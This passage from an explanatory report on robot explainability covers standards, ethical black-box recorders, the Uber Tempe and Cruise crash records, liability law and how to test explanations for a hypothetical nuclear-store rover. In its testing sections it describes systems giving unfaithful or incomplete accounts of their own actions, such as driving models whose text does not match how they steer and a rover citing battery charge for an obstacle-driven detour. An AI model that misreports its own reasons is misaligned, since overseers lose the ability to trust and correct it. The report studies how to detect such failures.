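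A newer specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, sets explainability objectives for a longer list of people, including developers, auditors, regulators and the subjects of AI decisions (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers AI systems in general, so a robot's maker would still have to work out what a passer-by needs.

### Trust as a hazard

The British standard BS 8611 is guidance for designers, so it gives nobody a right to question a robot. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) quotes a description of it as guidance on ethical risk assessment and "not a code of practice". Designers list the ways a robot could cause ethical harm and then look for ways to reduce each one. The current edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices*, also describes its scope as guidance on identifying potential ethical harm and controlling a robot's design throughout its life.

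The trade-press article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* reproduces an example hazard from the previous edition of the standard: a robot's inappropriate trust in a human. The associated risk is malign or inadequate human control, as when an operator edits the rover's map to get round the distance rule. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) lists that edition as withdrawn in March 2023.

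Winfield and others assessed the risks of an imaginary talking teddy bear. The child might come to believe that the bear cares about them, and the parents might rely on it too much. An explanation could reduce such hazards or increase them. For example, a bear that explained its behaviour by saying it loved the child would strengthen the child's belief that it cares.

### The ethical black box

The investigators' scale depends on a recorder, which its supporters call an ethical black box, after the flight recorder in an aircraft. It stores what the robot sensed, decided and did, and ideally why, so that someone can reconstruct an accident. Unlike the rover's Explainer, it doesn't answer questions, so a person has to interpret the data.

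*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) proposes a common format for these recorders. When Winfield and colleagues wrote, level 3 for investigators required a log that followed an existing standard, and no such standard existed for robots in general. A shared format would let investigators read recorders from different makers without learning a new system each time, and manufacturers could sell one recorder for many robots. Designers could also use the data for debugging, which gives them a reason to install a recorder before any law requires one.

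Social robots, such as companions and toys, can do psychological and social harm, and the proposal rests partly on the claim that this makes them riskier than industrial robots. That is hard to accept in general, since an industrial arm can kill someone. Such harm is a better argument for keeping recordings, because it is less visible than a crushed hand, and a recording may be the only evidence of what a companion robot said to a lonely person.

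Robohub's *the infrastructure of life part 2 transparency*, a post on the thinking behind the IEEE standard, goes further and argues that operating an autonomous system without such a recorder should be illegal. The Machinery Regulation goes part of the way towards that requirement for self-evolving machines, but reserves the data for a national authority.

### What the log showed in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in its 2019 report on the collision. (Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.)

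| Time before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Classified her by lidar as an unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
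| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Ended the delay, began to slow the car and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | Disengaged when the driver took the steering wheel |

The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. But each time it changed its classification, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross where there is no crossing. They had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason.

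People needed different things from this evidence, and much of what they needed was not in the log:

| Who | What they needed to know | Where the answer lay |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's engineers | Why the software failed to predict her path | The log and the code |
| The safety driver | That something was ahead, in time to brake | The software had the detection at 5.6 s but sounded no alert until 0.2 s |
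| Safety investigators | Why every safeguard failed at once | The log, video of the driver and the company's records |
| Prosecutors | Whether the driver was watching the road | Video of the driver and data from her phone |
| Herzberg's family | Whether the company or the driver was at fault | All of these, most of which other people held |

The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. They also named Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor oversight of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

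If the car had been able to answer "Why didn't you brake sooner?", a faithful reply would have been that it had classified Herzberg as a bicycle outside its path until 1.5 seconds before the impact. An engineer could have used that answer, but a court that heard only that answer would not have learned about the phone, the missing second person or the disabled brakes. A prosecutor decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

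### When the company does the explaining

After a serious accident, a company usually explains what its robot did, and the company can leave things out. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, which triggered it to pull over, so the taxi started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

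Cruise had the record, but its first reports to the federal road-safety regulator left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show officials the full video and had relied on it to convey what happened. Connection problems interrupted the playback at some meetings, and staff didn't mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the company agreed to a federal civil penalty of $1.5 million and, separately, admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

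Even when a video plays properly, someone still has to point out which part matters. But the regulators could show that the company's account was incomplete only because the recording existed. If the taxi had produced only a spoken summary that ended at the first stop, the omission might have gone undetected.

Waymo's explanation of a recent crash depended on which question it chose to answer. On 23 January 2026, one of its robotaxis hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle and had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

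If the braking figures are right, they show how well the car responded once it could see the child, but the federal regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been careful enough for a street outside a school, with children and double-parked cars around. The figures don't explain why the car was doing 17 mph there. To check the comparison with a human driver, the regulator would also need the data and assumptions behind the model.

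### What lawyers need to prove

Courts ask narrower questions than the public does. *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, by Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, starts from what a claimant has to prove in tort law, the law on compensation for harm. A claimant suing a producer generally has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. One suing a user has to show that the user was at fault or breached a duty, and that this caused the harm.

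Each element needs its own evidence. A failed sensor, or software untrained for the conditions, may show a defect. The fleet's failure rate may also matter, and one robot's reasoning trace can't provide it. To judge the user, the court needs to know when the user could reasonably rely on the system and whether they could have overridden it.

Buiten and colleagues also point out that courts need "second-order explanations", accounts of what the system had explained to its user at the time. Suppose the rover says "taking the safe route", the operator lets it proceed, and it runs over a technician's foot. The court would want the exact message from the rover's stored records, because the wording affects whether the operator was careless to believe it. In the Tempe case, a court would similarly want to know what anyone had told the driver about the one-second delay.

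They concede that a court may not need to know exactly what happened inside a complex system. It might be enough to show that the producer marketed the product irresponsibly or didn't test it for the place where it was used. They don't want producers to excuse themselves by saying "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know", and suggest that a producer should have to explain how it dealt with unpredictable behaviour. A court might also treat a product as defective if a reasonable and more explainable design was available. That would put pressure on manufacturers, though someone would first have to show that the more explainable design was at least as safe.

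They wrote while the EU was still revising its liability rules. The European Commission has since dropped a proposed directive on AI liability, but a new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants who show that their case is plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and the court can require the defendant to present it in an accessible and understandable form. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. These disclosure rules may become the closest thing to a right to an explanation for an injured bystander in Europe, but the bystander would have to sue to use them.

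A court is only one audience for an explanation of the same crash. For a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, Patel (2026) interviewed 26 people, including pedestrians, drivers, legal experts, first responders and AI developers, about a series of real crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. The thesis groups what they wanted to know by what the system had done: perceiving the scene, steering and braking, and warning the driver and disengaging. It also covers what the designers had done in building and training the system, which no log from the car would record.

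Patel concludes that an explanation must be technically accurate, but its adequacy depends mainly on the person's situation and what they intend to do with the explanation. This agrees with the template's goal, θ. The interviews tested a framework for turning people's questions into requirements, so they show that the questions can be classified, but not that explanations built to those requirements would satisfy the people who asked.

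### A duty to explain or a duty to keep records

A legal duty to explain would help people who can't use a record. Someone with a bruised leg won't hire an engineer to read a log, and the German data on who was driving doesn't show why the car failed to stop. A duty would also make a company commit to one account before it knows which version would help it most in court.

The opposing view is that testing and records protect people better than explanations do. Testing the Tempe software with someone crossing away from a crosswalk could have prevented the collision, whereas any explanation would have come after Herzberg's death. Winfield and colleagues report that the people drafting the IEEE standard disagreed over whether a system should interpret its own log, since the interpretation could add errors or bias. They also cite evidence that explanations can make people overconfident in a model.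 A law that rewarded fluent text could make this worse. A manufacturer could comply by adding a language model to a learned driving system, but the experiments on driving models showed that the text such systems produce may have little to do with how they steer.

The duties to keep a record and to state reasons protect against different things, so the law doesn't have to choose only one, but it makes sense to require the recorder first. Investigators can build an explanation from a good record, and they can use the record to catch a false explanation, as they did with Cruise. Without a record, nobody can check an explanation. It therefore also makes sense to give injured people, as well as authorities, access to the record. A duty to state reasons is most useful where someone can still act on them, and the Machinery Regulation creates roughly this kind of duty for the benefit of operators.

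Neither duty would have helped Guebara or Gordon-Washington much in the moment. A rule requiring a label on every robot in a public place would have helped them more and cost less. The label would list what the robot's buttons do, who runs it and which authority takes complaints.

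## Writing explainability requirements and testing them

A label beside an alert button is easy to add, but before the robot goes into the park, someone has to realise that people will need it. Requirements engineers try to discover such needs early. They work out whom the robot affects, ask those people what they would want to know, and turn the answers into conditions a tester can check.

### Whom to ask

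Luckcuck and colleagues advise consulting representative samples of all of a system's stakeholders, because the explanations have to suit everyone whose trust in the system depends on them. Leue and colleagues distinguish stakeholders, who have an interest in the system, from addressees, who receive its explanations. Some stakeholders are never addressees. For example, a technician who enters the waste store after a patrol may never question the rover, but may know that people work in Bay 3 on Tuesdays, which affects what the rover should tell the operator.

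A list of people who might ask questions would leave out that technician. It could also leave out the licence holder, the company that answers to the regulator for everything in the store. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) says that operators in nuclear power plants must be able to understand and predict the automation, and that after a failure, licence holders and regulators must be able to trace what it did.

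### Scenarios and examples

Few people can say in the abstract what a robot should explain, so researchers ask them about specific situations. Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022), in *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?*, interviewed people with a stake in nuclear robotics. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, the interviewers gave 16 people scenarios, asked what information they wanted, and compared the findings with how people explain things.

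That comparison matters because designers may assume that a robot should explain itself as a colleague would. An operator might ask a rover when its sensor was last calibrated, but would be unlikely to ask a colleague when they last had an eye test. Luckcuck and colleagues present the study as a starting point, and 16 interviews can show that a need exists but not how common it is.

They also mention a method that uses short stories involving ethical requirements, because people who are asked directly may give the answer that makes them look good. For example, any operator would probably claim to want a full account of every safety rule, but might answer more honestly after reading a story in which that account delays the end of a shift.

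Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, studied software that plans routes for many robots or game characters at once. They first interviewed four experts, for about an hour each, about their work in warehouses, mining, construction and computer games. They used the interviews to draft a list of questions and explanations, and built three simple programs as working examples that could answer "Why does this robot take path Y instead of Z?"

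- One program forced the robot onto path Z, planned everything again and reported whether the result was worse.
- Another searched for the priority the robot would need before Z became the best path.
- The last looked for changes to the map that would make Z the best path.

Ten experts then completed a questionnaire. They looked at three planning problems and wrote their own explanations before criticising ready-made ones and the draft list. The researchers stopped recruiting when the answers contained no new kinds of question or explanation.

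The final list has more than 20 questions, from why a robot waited so long in one place to why the same area is always congested. The ten experts added only two of these questions, but they contributed several new kinds of explanation, including a chain of events in which one robot's wait delays a second robot and then a third. They also complained that one example explanation covered a robot's path but not its effects on the other robots, a gap that would have been hard to notice without an example.

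The study also suggests that managers would want to know how well a plan does on the measures they care about, while engineers would want "as many knobs as possible" for changing the robots' behaviour. But the interviewees were research leads and a professor, so this is what experts think managers want. Brandao and colleagues leave studies with warehouse engineers and other end users to future work.

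They also rewrote every question as a "why" question. "What should I change to get behaviour X?" became "Why did I not get behaviour X?", with the necessary change as the answer. This makes the list tidier, but a rover could answer the new question with a cause and never mention the change. Requirements are safer if they keep the words people used.

One interviewee doubted that explanations were the priority where people work alongside robots, and thought it more urgent for robots to move as people expect, so that nobody needs to ask. Brandao and colleagues reply that people may learn to predict complex behaviour only after long experience, and that explanations could shorten this process. Still, before writing a requirement to answer a question, it is worth checking whether changing the robot would remove the need to ask it.

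Such a change is easiest before the robot exists. *Co-designing explainable robots* (Gebellí, Ros and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes designing the interface with users before developing the robot's functions and autonomous behaviour, using a geriatric unit at an intermediate care centre as an example. *Participatory design for explainable robots* (Gebellí, Ros and Garrell Zulueta, 2024) divides the process into three steps: finding out with users what makes an application usable, designing an interface that they understand, and then developing the robot. The researchers carried out the first steps with different stakeholders in the unit.

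When the interface is designed first, engineers can see which facts the robot will have to store. But users may ask for answers that no robot could give faithfully, so an engineer should take part in the design. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* describes a possible interface of this kind for a rehabilitation unit. A patrolling robot alerts the nursing staff by phone if it finds, for example, a patient on the floor. The explanation is optional, so a nurse can go to the patient first and find out later how the robot detected the fall.

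### What people cannot say in advance

People may not know what they will need from a robot they have never used. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (2025) argues that traditional design methods often miss real needs because users know little about robots and because design sessions are disconnected from the places where the robots will work. It proposes designing with people repeatedly, on site.

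*Situated Participatory Design* (2023), a study of robots for older adults in assisted living, gives some reason to think that seeing or using a robot helps people say what they need from it. Caregivers who had seen the robot at work had more concrete opinions about it. Residents had to deal with the robot without researchers present. One resident thought it was "marvelous" but felt "inadequate" to interact with it, and wanted it to give instructions along the way. These are observations, not a comparison between groups, but few people would think of the resident's request from a description alone.

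Even people who have used a robot may not question what they take for granted. In a design session, Cogo Guebara would probably not have asked whether the patrol robot's alert button reached the police, because she would have assumed it did. A scenario in which someone presses the button and nobody comes would have raised the question. Scenarios should therefore include failures of the things people assume will work.

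Some needs will come up only after the robot is in use. The rover's Explainer could save every question it fails to answer, and engineers could review the list each month. They can add a new kind of answer only if the rover has stored the data for it, so it makes sense to record somewhat more than the first requirements call for.

### A scoresheet and a ladder

The next step is to turn these needs into conditions the robot must meet, and existing guidance offers little help with this. Winikoff and colleagues developed their scoresheet because they found the standards too high-level. A European self-assessment list for trustworthy AI has only two questions on explainability: whether the developers explained the system's decisions to users, and whether they continuously survey users about their understanding. IEEE 7001 goes further, but its worked example of a medical diagnosis system does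 not cover how to check that an explanation matches the actual reason for a diagnosis.

The scoresheet records the following.

| Part | What the assessor records |
|---|---|
| Access | Whether people can get the source code, any training data, the developers and trusted experts in the field |
| Veracity | Whether the reliability of explanations is low or high, and what ensures it |
| Global explanations | Whether anyone has explained how the system works and how well |
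| Features of local explanations | Whether they adapt to the person, are interactive, state a confidence level and say how far they generalise |
| Concepts | Whether they refer to beliefs, goals, actions, preferences and so on |
| Question types | Which questions about the past, the future and hypothetical cases the system can answer |
| Automation | Whether the system generates explanations fully, partly or not at all |

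Winikoff and colleagues tried it on six systems. One was a mobile robot that performs tasks such as serving hot coffee with sugar. Its planning software logs what it did and why, so the robot scores high for veracity and the log holds the information needed to answer many types of question. However, a developer has to put each answer together by hand, which would be too slow for an operator with six seconds, though an accident investigator could wait. The scoresheet has no entry for how long an answer takes, so anyone assessing the rover would need to add one.

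So far only its creators have used it, and only to assess existing systems. They suggest that a buyer could also use it to specify a new system, but have not tested this. A tick beside "Why not?" means that a system can answer such questions, but doesn't show whether the answers help anyone.

*A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, by Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, instead arranges explainability in four levels. Its example is a hospital robot that competes with a nurse for a medical kit in an emergency.

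| Level | What the system does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains nothing | The nurse gets no explanation |
| 2 | Recognises that something needs explaining and collects data about the circumstances | Sensors record where the robot and the nurse are |
| 3 | Explains a particular case | The nurse learns that the robot's speed most reduced her chance of getting the kit |
| 4 | Explains how changes in circumstances affect the result on average | A doctor learns that walking too fast tends to make the robot's mission less likely to succeed |

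Each level above the first comes with a list of what engineers have to build, such as a way to measure the circumstances while the robot is working. The scoresheet has no such list, but it records differences that a single scale of levels leaves out. A level 4 system isn't necessarily more useful to an operator asking about one detour, and the levels don't distinguish "Why did you?" questions from "Why can't you?" questions.

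Faithfulness also gets less attention in the framework. Bersani and colleagues suggest training a model to predict who will get the kit, then using a second, simpler model to explain the prediction, so the nurse would hear only an approximate account of a forecast. This may be acceptable for the result of a race, which no single component decides, but it would be a poor substitute for the trace in explaining the rover's detour.

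### Requirements for the rover

The table below gives example requirements for the rover, with invented times and pass marks. It includes one question about a future action because a technician mainly needs to know what the rover will do next.

| Who asks | Question | Time available | What the rover must do | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Past action: "Why did you turn away from B?" | 6 seconds | Say where it is going and give every reason it abandoned B | The message ends within 4 seconds of the turn, and operators correctly stop the rover or let it continue in 90 of 100 simulated detours |
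| Operator | Future inaction: "Why won't you enter Bay 3?" | 1 minute | Name every unmet condition and what would change it | The answer starts within 2 seconds, and operators pick the right next step in 90 of 100 trials |
| Inspector | Future inaction: "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" | 10 minutes | Name every blocking rule and the belief behind it | The answer is complete in all of 3,000 simulated dry runs, and no command reaches the motors |
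| Inspector | Past action: "Why is there no reading at B?" | 1 day | Supply a dated report with evidence and gaps | Inspectors who have only the report identify the unchecked drums in 95 of 100 trials |
| Developer | Past action: "Why did the agent choose C?" | 1 hour | Supply the full trace, including rejected plans | Developers find a planted fault within the hour in 16 of 20 trials |
| Technician | Future action: "Are you coming in here?" | 3 seconds | Signal before entering the bay | Technicians stand clear of a harmless mock-up in 99 of 100 trials |

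The choice of trials can make a test too easy. Suppose the operator should stop the rover in only 10 of the 100 simulated detours. An operator who ignored every message and never pressed the button would be right in the other 90, and the rover would pass. To prevent this, stopping should be correct in about half the trials. The team should also test similar operators who get no explanation, because if they do equally well, the explanation isn't what helped the first group.

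Engineers can write part of the inspector's requirement as a logical formula for a model checker. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating such formulas into ordinary language for people without formal training. The inspector could then notice, for instance, that the formula covers driving to a waypoint but not returning to the charger.

### When requirements conflict

The rover can avoid many conflicts over secrecy and overload by giving people different answers from the same record, as it did for the missed reading at Waypoint B. If the licence holder wants the rover to read out every caveat to protect the company from blame, the operator's need should still come first, because the operator has only a few seconds. The caveats can go in the log.

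Requests for secrecy are harder to settle when the person making them has something to hide. Winikoff and colleagues point out that developers may be reluctant to share information that would reveal a weakness in the system. For example, a manufacturer could call a faulty obstacle detector a trade secret. The inspector can agree to keep the details confidential, but the manufacturer should not be the only one to decide what the inspector sees.

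Giving each asker a separate answer doesn't settle conflicts over privacy, because people object to the record itself. In the hospital example, the sensors measure people's positions and muscular fatigue, and the software infers how often they ignore instructions. The software could tell a doctor that a patient's inattention is the main cause of their stress. That might help the doctor, but the patient may not want anyone to record their inattention. If a nurse asks why the robot got to the kit first, the answer would be based partly on data about her, and a manager might use that data to judge her work.

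The designers have to decide whether an explanation is worth the recording it requires. The rover has to log the operator's commands, but it doesn't need to measure the operator's fatigue. The store could use the command log only for safety reviews and delete it on a fixed date unless there has been an incident.

Cost can also decide what gets built, since each row in the table needs software, stored data and repeated tests. Winikoff and colleagues consider it clearly less desirable for people to construct explanations by hand, but if an inspector asks for a report only twice a year, an engineer could write it from the trace within the day allowed. It would be better to spend the money saved on the operator's and technician's messages, which nobody has time to write by hand.

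### Why satisfaction is not enough

Bersani and colleagues make a requirement measurable by setting a threshold. An explanation passes if

*Q* ≥ ε

where *Q* is its measured quality and ε is the minimum that the recipient will accept. In one example, the nurse rates a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, and the system passes if the average exceeds 4.

An average rating can hide serious failures. If eight nurses give an explanation a 5 and two give it a 1 because it sent them to the wrong storeroom, the average is 4.2 and the system passes. The eight might also have been misled without noticing. Bersani and colleagues instead propose generating several explanations of the same event and measuring how much they vary. But explainers trained on the same data can all give the same wrong explanation.

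People may also be rating the robot's manner. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) describes a study in which participants preferred robots that communicated in language, especially one that gave reasons for its actions. They attributed emotional intelligence to these robots even without evidence that they were making the right decisions. A good rating shouldn't be enough to pass, but ratings are still worth collecting because operators will stop reading messages that annoy them.

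Testers can measure understanding by asking people to predict what the rover will do in a new situation, and task performance by counting mistakes and timing the work. They also need to measure whether people's reliance on the rover fits its reliability, meaning that people accept its decisions when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The figures below come from an invented example in which the rover makes 100 detours, 20 of them mistaken, and stopping a mistaken detour always corrects the mistake.

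| What the operator hears | Mistaken detours stopped (of 20) | Correct detours left alone (of 80) | Good results (of 100) | Detours accepted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| The reasons in the trace | 12 | 76 | 88 | 84 |
| "Taking the safe route" | 2 | 80 | 82 | 98 |

A tester who treated acceptance as a sign of trust would choose the slogan. The slogan also produces slightly more good results than silence, although operators who hear it miss 18 of the 20 mistakes. If a needless stop wastes a minute and a mistaken detour could injure someone, silence is better than the slogan. The tester therefore has to count needless stops and mistaken detours separately and weigh them by the harm they do.

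### Testing whether the explanation is faithful

None of those measures shows whether an explanation matches the rover's actual reasons. To test this, Winikoff and colleagues suggest looking for two situations in which the system behaves differently but its explanation mentions only what the situations have in common.

Suppose the rover goes to C when there is an obstacle on the way to B, and goes to B when the route is clear, with a 71% charge both times. If it explains the detour only by its battery charge, the explanation must be false or incomplete, because the charge was the same when it went to B. A tester can search automatically for pairs of situations like this and choose those that are hardest for the rover to explain.

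An unfaithful explanation can still pass this test. If the radiation level also differed between the two situations, the rover could cite radiation and pass, even though the obstacle made it turn. The tester should change one thing at a time and check that the behaviour changes when the stated reason does. They can also compare each of the rover's statements with the trace and check that the answer hasn't left out another reason that would affect the operator's decision.

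The number of trials limits what any of these tests can establish. If the rover gives no unfaithful answers in 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 trials without a failure, that upper limit falls to about 0.1%. Running thousands of trials is practical in simulation, but the result holds only for situations like the simulated ones.

Trials with people are slower and less precise. If operators choose correctly in 90 of 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. The uncertainty is greater if five operators did 20 trials each. The team also has to repeat the relevant tests whenever someone changes the rover's plans or its Explainer.
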